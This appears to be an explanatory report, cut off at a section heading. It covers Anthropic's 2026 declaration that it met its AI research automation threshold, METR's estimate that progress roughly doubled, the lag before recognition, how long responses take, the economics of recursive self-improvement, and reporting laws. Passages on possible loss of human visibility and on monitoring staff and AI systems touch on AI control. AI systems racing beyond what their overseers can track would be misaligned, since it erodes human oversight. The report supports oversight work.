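# What developers and governments could do within months of an AI research automation trigger

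## What an AI research automation trigger is and how one fired in 2026

An AI research automation trigger is a threshold that an AI developer sets in advance for how far AI performs or speeds up AI research, together with a response the developer promises once it meets the threshold. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI systems do a large share of the work of building their successors. Each generation may then come sooner than the last, leaving people less time to test it, secure it and write rules for it. The strong form of this loop is called recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it had met its own threshold of this kind. That made it a practical question what a developer or a government can still do in the months after a trigger, and which measures would take longer than that.

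A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most here. Training begins with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for success. Internal use means a developer's use of a model, released or not, for its own work, including research on the next model. A finished model can be used this way well before the public sees it, and some models never go on sale. Research automation happens through internal use, so anyone who watches only released products sees it late.

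Developers put their triggers in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary and has rewritten the threshold for AI research automation several times.

### Two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic will consider the threshold for automated research met in either of two cases.

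One is replacement, meaning that Anthropic's models would have to be able to "fully substitute" for every research scientist and engineer the company employs, at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. A model that handled nearly everything but still needed a few people to decide which experiments deserve a large training run would not meet this standard, even if the company already worked completely differently from two years before.

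The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve. It measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. Second, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

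Some of this wording makes the trigger fire early, and some delays it. "Expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast, and "plausible" sets a standard well below proof that AI caused the speed-up. But the second baseline is the company's best earlier stretch rather than its average one, and the last condition requires a judgement about where the curve goes next. Well-informed people could disagree about whether the same data meet the threshold, as roughly happened in the autumn of 2026.

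The July version also settled a question that had come up inside the company: whether AI meets the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown in progress from other sources, perhaps because computing power stops growing so fast. Suppose the pace of progress would have halved without AI but stays the same with it. AI is then doubling the pace compared with a world without it, yet the observed pace has not changed. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because such a trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. The reasoning fits the stated aim of catching "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but it leaves a gap. A developer in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress, which matters for human oversight, and no trigger would have fired. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".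 The July revision of the wording was the second in just over three months, after one on 2 April.

### Why doubling the pace is harder than doubling productivity

The acceleration factor is the current pace of capability progress divided by the pace in a baseline period. A factor of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did in the baseline period. Anthropic added a footnote to its policy to prevent the common misreading that researchers get twice as much done.

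In its example, a developer in a baseline year trains with three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Multiplying these gains gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The factor is squared, not doubled to 18, because this kind of progress adds up on a logarithmic scale.

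Productivity is an input to that process. A developer whose researchers each get twice as much done is in about the position of a developer with twice the staff, and twice the staff does not produce results twice as fast if everyone is waiting for the same chips. Economists often model this with an exponent below one. If the pace rises with the square root of research labour, then doubling productivity raises the pace by a factor of only about 1.4, and a doubled pace takes four times the productivity. With an exponent of a quarter it takes sixteen times. (These exponents are illustrations, not estimates.)

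The 2026 figures from Anthropic vary in this way. The company reported that in the second quarter its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, used this figure to estimate the change in a researcher's total output, of which coding is only part. He found that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reported that users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR put the rise in the pace of progress at 1.9 times.

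The twelvefold figure should be discounted heavily, because it comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and describes people using the newest model, whereas the pace is an average over about a year. But even if staff overstated their productivity threefold, it would still have risen fourfold while the pace had not quite doubled. The trigger's wording therefore matters a good deal. On Kwa's estimate, one worded "researchers are twice as productive" would have fired by the second quarter of 2026, months before Anthropic made any declaration.

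### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework, much like Anthropic's, has one "critical capability level" for automating machine-learning research and another for accelerating it. In October 2026 the forecasting service FutureSearch noted that the model card accompanying Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google would report reaching one of them before the end of 2027.

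OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The upper level, like Anthropic's threshold, can be met in two ways, by a superhuman research agent or by speed. To meet it by speed, a generation's worth of improvement must take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace must last for several months. This is an acceleration factor of five, whereas Anthropic's is two, so the same speedup could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's speed test.

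On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", a long-standing goal it had set itself. Reaching that goal is different from declaring a framework level met. Whether OpenAI reached the goal is also open to dispute. FutureSearch put the chance that the announcement satisfies a strict reading of the milestone at 43%, with most of the doubt concerning the word "autonomous".

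### From the August risk report to the November determination

Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That thirty-day gap is the longest the policy allows. The covered period ended one week after the new wording of the threshold took effect.

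In the public version, Anthropic stated that it had not met the threshold because AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company also disclosed that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, but it thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

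Anthropic was less certain in the private version than in the public one, as the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026) shows by comparing the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added a sentence that was not made public in August, saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

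Anthropic gave METR the private version of its Risk Report to review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

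A factor of 1.97 is 1.5 per cent short of 2, and no measure of AI progress is anywhere near that precise, so the figure cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It also covers only the pace of progress, while the threshold also depends on the cause and on where the trend is heading. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards the view that the company had not crossed it by July, which seems fair. The public wording, "Not yet by a factor of 2", is weaker. It matched the central estimate, but readers in August had no way to know how close the call was. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told them more.

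On the same day, METR published a wider study of Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace had about doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further than the review had. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that, on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised that Anthropic would report in the coming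 weeks on how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its policy.

The declaration came from an unexpected source, the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in order to sell shares to the public. An American company's registration statement contains the prospectus for its shares. *Anthropic's S-1*, in The National Law Review, records that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing on 2 November. A second amendment followed on 10 November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Nicholas Zinner (2026) compared the three texts, which differ in small but revealing ways.

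On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until after it happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models. It also removed a statement that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

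One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the model's safety document, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. This is consistent with the determination of 10 November, which is about where the company expects its research to go, because the card is about only one model. Anthropic met its threshold by the acceleration route alone, based on acceleration it expected rather than observed.

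Several duties in the Responsible Scaling Policy depend on a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold. For example, if a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must examine the report. Anthropic's determination was about expected models rather than a specific one, so it is not obvious which of these duties it triggers. One duty does cover future models. If Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the filing, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow.

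Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public notice was a passage in the same amendment in which, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78, valuing the company at up to about $1.02 trillion. A prospectus is an unusual place for a safety declaration, and it is hard to judge from this one how alarmed Anthropic was. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose known risks, and some investors will take a doubled pace of progress as good news.

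### The recognition lag

If the models of 15 July crossed the threshold, 118 days passed before Anthropic told the public, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. The August report came out 30 days after 15 July, METR published its review 83 days after that, and the second amendment followed 5 days later.

The 118 days are only a possible length for the lag. Most of the researchers closest to the data doubt that the crossing had happened by July, and if they are right, the lag was shorter. It could also have been longer, because 15 July is just the date on which the report's coverage ended. In November, Anthropic made a new judgement on a different basis and did not say that it had been wrong in July.

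Still, the figure matters for planning a response, because at an acceleration factor of 2, 118 days bring as much progress as about 236 days, or nearly eight months, at the old pace. METR's report covers three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Two new models therefore finished training between the possible crossing and the declaration.

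The evidence comes so late mostly because of the order of events. Researchers find an improvement with AI help, and the developer builds it into a training run that takes weeks or months. Nobody can test the model on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare their models, until the run ends. By the time a benchmark score goes up, the research behind it is long over, and the staff are already using the new model to work on the next one. Anthropic conceded in its filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

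A single good score doesn't establish a trend either. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight and an analyst compares the most recent twelve months with an earlier year. The measured speedup would be 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six, and 2 only after a full year. The analyst can detect the change sooner by guessing when it happened and measuring only from then, but this leaves fewer models to work with and a wider margin of error. METR assumed the change came in October 2025 and had about a year of later data, including data on models the public has never seen. Its estimate of 1.9 still had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company's true speedup could be well below the threshold or far above it.

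Outsiders are further behind. Mowshowitz points out that, from the released models alone, one could argue that capabilities took a single step up with Claude Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. That reading doesn't fit the data once the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's published estimates also changed quickly. By his account, the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's reports, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model.

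Faster signals, such as merged code and staff surveys, measure inputs, and the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to infer the pace from them. That leaves forecasts, and Anthropic's policy uses the word "expect" so that the company can rely on them. Anthropic's choice in November was right on this point, because a developer that waits for the benchmark trend to settle will make its safety decision after the work that the decision was supposed to govern.

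The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing, and the company did not say in its filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A government that read the amendment on 10 November learned that a threshold had been met, but could not tell from the text whether the doubling was still months away or had begun before the end of summer.

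## How much time a response has

How much that uncertainty matters depends on how long a response takes. The lead time of a response runs from the decision to act until the action has its intended effect. It includes time to start, spent on drafting, negotiating, hiring and getting access, and time to finish, spent on the work itself. For METR's study of Anthropic, McCandlish wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that the two organisations set the work in motion "earlier in the year". METR then worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published on 5 November, so the time to finish was 85 days. Anyone who allowed only 85 days for a similar study would be late, because preparation takes additional time.

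### When a response comes soon enough to matter

A response must meet three conditions to come soon enough to matter. The most obvious is that it must be finished before the next generation of models is doing the research. Developers design their tests and safeguards for a particular model's abilities. Their researchers switch to a better model as soon as they have one, so a late safeguard would be designed for a model they no longer use.

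A response must also come while the decision it is meant to change is still open. For each model, a developer decides whether to start the training run, then whether to let staff use the finished model for research, and then whether to sell it. METR's review of the August risk report came too late to affect how Anthropic used its July models over the summer, but in time to affect decisions about their successors.

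Finally, the effect has to last. Suppose a developer halts a large training run for a month but lets its researchers continue small experiments. When the run restarts, it can use the methods they improved during that month, so part of the delay disappears. Other responses lose their effect sooner when progress speeds up. A set of tests that would have stayed difficult for a year at the old pace stays difficult for about six months at an acceleration factor of 2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were already getting harder to measure, and it looked only at public models.

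### What METR measured at Anthropic

All three tests depend on the pace of progress, and METR's November study is the best evidence on that. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

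The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR calculated the ratio of 1.9 by comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the scatter in the data under one method of analysis. Under other reasonable methods, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3,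 and that wider range is the better one to use for planning.

The choice of break date matters a lot when there are few models. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compared Anthropic's own estimates for two break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, close to the date METR later used, the index went from rising 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, a few months later, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The higher figure rested almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about another 34 points by October, which is inconsistent with METR's result. The lower figure has held up with another half a year of data, which is the main reason to take it seriously.

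METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear standard of success. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index holds more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps by itself) than Epoch's, which leans towards hard mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index the most because he thinks these skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. But success at such tasks is easy to check, so the index may overstate progress at vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue. METR acknowledges this, and also that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the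 index had at times understated gains in real-world use.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not get the speed-up by expanding its training compute faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the original. A developer that stopped using AI in its research would then lose most of the speed-up, but not all of it. This is a rough estimate, since the 80% figure is a guess.

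Before this result, METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It has little confidence in that finding, because it changed its mind several times as new details came in. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

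### How long a model generation lasts

Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 between roughly mid-July and the end of September, about five weeks apart on average.

Five weeks is probably too short for a true generation, since large training runs can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Either Anthropic overlaps its runs, or some of these models are variants of the same underlying one. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay suspects they are variants (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models on METR's graph, and the scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. If so, only Model 4 clearly belongs to a new generation.

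Defining a generation by the size of the improvement is more informative. The index rose by about 8 points between Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to Forecasting AI Futures' reading of the graph. A gain of that size took about six months at the old rate of 15.5 points a year, but takes a little over three months at 28.8 points a year. Three months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a generation, and five weeks is a cautious one for the arrival of any better model.

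Developers and governments have less than the full interval to respond, because the next model is usually already in training when a developer declares that it has met a trigger. If Model 4 started a generation and the next generation takes just over three months, it would arrive between mid-December and early February. That would leave one to three months after Anthropic's declaration on 10 November, with the rest of the interval lost to the recognition lag.

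### What each month of delay costs

Calendar months understate what happens during a response. A better measure is the number of baseline months, meaning how long the same progress would have taken at the old pace. If a(t) is the acceleration factor t months after the decision and T is the lead time, the cost is the integral of the factor over the lead time:

baseline months = ∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt

When the factor stays at 2, this is just multiplication. A three-month response costs 6 baseline months and a six-month response costs 12.

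Assume instead that the factor starts at 2 and doubles every six months. Nobody has measured such a trend, and it is used here only to illustrate compounding. Then a(t) = 2 × 2^(t/6), and the integral is about 17.3 × (2^(T/6) − 1). A three-month response allows about 7.2 baseline months of progress, and a six-month response about 17.3. The extra progress is modest at first and then grows quickly, because the factor reaches 4 after six months and 8 after a year.

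For the shorter responses, uncertainty about today's pace matters more than uncertainty about compounding. If the pace stays constant within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a six-month response takes between 7.8 and 18 baseline months, a wider gap than the one between 12 months without compounding and 17.3 with it. Compounding becomes the larger uncertainty only for lead times beyond about ten months.

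Responses fall behind at different rates because AI can speed up some of the protective work too. Chan and colleagues think that in computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, they think AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but someone would still have to manufacture each vaccine dose and give it to a patient. Much of what a government does also includes steps that AI can't speed up much. A consultation period or a negotiation between countries takes about as long at an acceleration factor of 2 as at 1.

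### Whether the acceleration compounds

Chan and colleagues make the fullest case that the factor could keep rising. Their September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that the feedback loop could run quickly because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. They also estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's existing compute could do the work of at least several million such researchers.

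Against this, each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. The paper weighs the two forces with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour raises the rate of progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software increases E in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). As software improves, progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r, and the dividing line is r = 1.

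The paper takes its values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r in three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, when a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

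These estimates are weak support for a forecast. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where the loop fades out. The data come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may be due to the added compute. The paper acknowledges this and also lists reasons why r could be higher, such as the fact that the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training.

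The value of λ looks doubtful too. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would produce about 2.6 times the rate of progress, even though the paper warns that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If r is unchanged but λ is 0.5, the square-root relation used in the earlier productivity example, the tenfold increase takes about 44 months instead of 17. The loop still compounds, but it barely changes what a developer can do in half a year.

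Even with the paper's own values, the pace rises fairly slowly at first, taking about nine and a half months to double and under five more to double again. If the acceleration factor started at 2 and followed that curve, a six-month response would span about 14.4 baseline months, between the figures for a constant factor and for one that doubles every six months. The curve applies only once AI does all of the research, which is not yet true anywhere. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life".

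Tom Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter standard in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI could keep it going even with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of training compute. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of that work, AI has not reached this point, but gains from the newest systems are probably getting close.

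This is compatible with METR's finding of a doubled pace. Developers are still buying chips and hiring people, and while those inputs grow, a loop that could not run by itself can still push the speedup well above a factor of 2. Whether the loop needs outside inputs does affect which responses would work. A limit on new compute would remove an input the acceleration depends on, but if it came after the loop stopped needing outside inputs, it would be too late to stop the pace from rising.

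The factor can also rise simply because AI takes over more of the work. If AI does half of all research tasks instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the pace doubles and then stays there. A factor of 4 requires AI to do three quarters of the tasks, and a factor of 10 requires nine tenths. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If the share keeps growing like this, it could raise the pace through 2027 even if r is below 1. Tasks that are hard to automate would limit the speedup, though, and there is no good data on which tasks those are.

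Compute for experiments could be a harder limit. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that a software-driven explosion is impossible if researchers need proportionally larger experiments as their main training runs grow. It is unclear whether they do, because small experiments sometimes predict large runs well, but some ideas that work at small scale do nothing at large scale. METR, which saw far more of Anthropic's data than any other outsider, found no sign that compute for experiments would hold back progress within a year, but it has little confidence in this finding.

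Training time is different because it limits how often new models arrive more than how much each one improves. If a large run still takes three months, a higher acceleration factor means a bigger jump from one model to the next. Developers and governments might then have as many weeks to respond as before, but face a much more capable model at the end. Developers can partly get around the limit by training an existing model further, which may explain the five-week intervals.

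Some observers think the doubling is largely a one-off. dprkay finds that a sudden jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data well. Accelerations have had ordinary causes before. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That change in how models were built did not require AI to do the research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. Anthropic's index showed no such slowdown by October, but the forecast period has another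 year left.

At the other extreme, some people extrapolate from current trends. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI research speeding up sharply during 2027 as AI takes over the work. Mowshowitz judges that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This outcome is possible, but the extrapolation is unreliable. The share in Anthropic's figures rose from 1% to 26% in five months on the tasks that were easiest to hand over, and the last quarter may take much longer than the first.

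The assumptions translate into very different amounts of progress during a response:

| Assumption about the pace | Three-month response | Six-month response | Twelve-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doubling was a one-off and the old pace returns | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| A one-off jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 4.9 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| A constant factor of 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| The full-automation curve, starting from 2 | 6.5 | 14.4 | 38 |
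| A factor of 2 that doubles every six months | 7.2 | 17.3 | 52 |

*Cost of a response in baseline months.*

A return to the old pace is the least likely of these, since it would require the newest models to depart from a trend they have followed so far. Among the others, the amount of AI progress made during a three-month response varies by less than half, so a developer or government can plan one without settling the dispute. Planning a year-long response does depend on who is right, because the progress made in that time ranges from less than two years' worth to more than four.

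More evidence could narrow the range, but the companies hold most of it. To estimate r properly, economists would need to know how a developer divides its research spending among staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report these figures, because existing rules either do not properly cover AI research inside the companies or do not specify what to report.

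## Telling the government

A developer can tell its government on the day it decides that it has met a trigger, without waiting for a reporting rule. No other response needs less preparation. Notice gives officials time to act, though it does not slow the research or make any model safer. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, argue that society's ability to limit the harm from a dangerous capability depends on how much time passes between a developer disclosing it to governments and its spreading to malicious or careless people. Faster progress is likely to shorten that time, so each week of delay in telling officials matters more.

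### From an internal finding to a briefing

First, someone with the authority to speak for the developer signs a dated statement confirming that it has met the threshold and giving the evidence and any doubts. The developer should include those doubts in its notice to the government rather than delay the notice to resolve them. METR's estimate of the acceleration factor still had a wide margin of error after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, so another week or two of checking would not have reduced the uncertainty much.

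Deciding what to disclose is harder, because the best evidence of a speed-up is also a trade secret. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in METR's study by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both are good reasons to keep the material from the public, but they apply much less to a confidential document for a few officials. A developer can therefore write a short letter that officials may share and put the sensitive evidence in a restricted annex.

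Anthropic has already assembled material that would suit such an annex. It gave METR a non-public supplement for a review of its February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes the supplement, which included an internal review of the report, some results of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from its staff survey on model use, with details of the follow-up. With updated versions of these documents, the company could answer many of the questions an official is likely to ask.

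The developer then chooses a recipient and sends the notice in writing, so there is a record of what officials knew and when. Within days, the people who did the measurements should brief officials, because a policy team may not be able to explain why the acceleration factor is 1.9 under one method and 1.4 under another. The two sides also agree on a schedule of updates. At a factor of 2, quarterly updates would leave officials behind by what used to be six months of progress. Monthly updates are more sensible, with an extra one whenever the company starts a large training run or lets its researchers use a new model.

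### What a useful notice contains

Officials need enough detail to work out which decisions are still open. A useful notice would cover five things:

- The acceleration factor, with the baseline, the method, the margin of error and the developer's forecast for the next six months. If the company met the trigger by expectation, as Anthropic did, the forecast is the main evidence.
- The share of research that AI does, and how the company measured it. Anthropic's 26% for August would be far higher if it counted all work in which AI took some part.
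- Each unreleased model in internal use, with the date its training ended, its test results and the work that staff give it.
- The safeguards on those models, with the ones in operation listed apart from the ones the company is planning.
- The next large training run, including its planned start and end, its computing power, the improvement the company expects from it, and the last date on which the company could still change the plan.

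Chan and colleagues would add information about human control: how the company decides to widen internal use of a model, where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and what incidents internal systems have caused. This information matters because, as Zinner reports, Anthropic warned in its own filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work. Under its policy, Anthropic plans for a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. An official would want to know how much of that recording was already in place on 10 November.

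The training run is the most important item to require in the notice, because it concerns a choice the company has not yet made. Long before Anthropic's declaration, METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommended that US officials prepare to require reports of training runs above some scale, and that they measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. Reporting only a run's size would miss part of the problem, because a modest run that improves an automated researcher could matter more than a larger one that improves a consumer product.

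### What the law requires

Three jurisdictions have reporting rules that apply to frontier developers. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

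| Rules | Recipient | Deadline after an incident | Duties when there has been no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
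| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No notice tied to a research automation threshold |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and its AI Office | Without undue delay | Notice within two weeks when a model meets the Act's test for systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A safety report on each model at release, with regular updates |

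None of these rules requires a developer to report that it has met an AI research automation trigger. The incident deadlines do not apply, because a doubled pace of research is not an incident under any of the rules.

California's SB 53 comes closest. A developer that has assessed the catastrophic risk from using its models internally must send the state a summary, even if it never sells those models. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, of certain kinds, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A company could conclude that its research had doubled in speed and that this risk remained low, as Anthropic and METR both did for July's models. Its summary could then comply with the law without giving the acceleration factor. If summaries are sent every three months, a finding made just after one might also go unreported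 for almost that long.

The EU's AI Act has the better design for a threshold notice, but it applies to a different threshold. Developers have two weeks to give notice once a model meets the test or they learn that it will, so the duty covers expected models, much as Anthropic's "expect" does. The test is whether a single model's capabilities are high enough, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Frontier models passed that mark years ago, and a change in the pace of research does not trigger a new notice. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers models that stay inside the company. Legislators could close much of the gap by keeping the two-week deadline and adding a second test that is met when research speeds up by a stated factor.

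### Whether Anthropic told a government first

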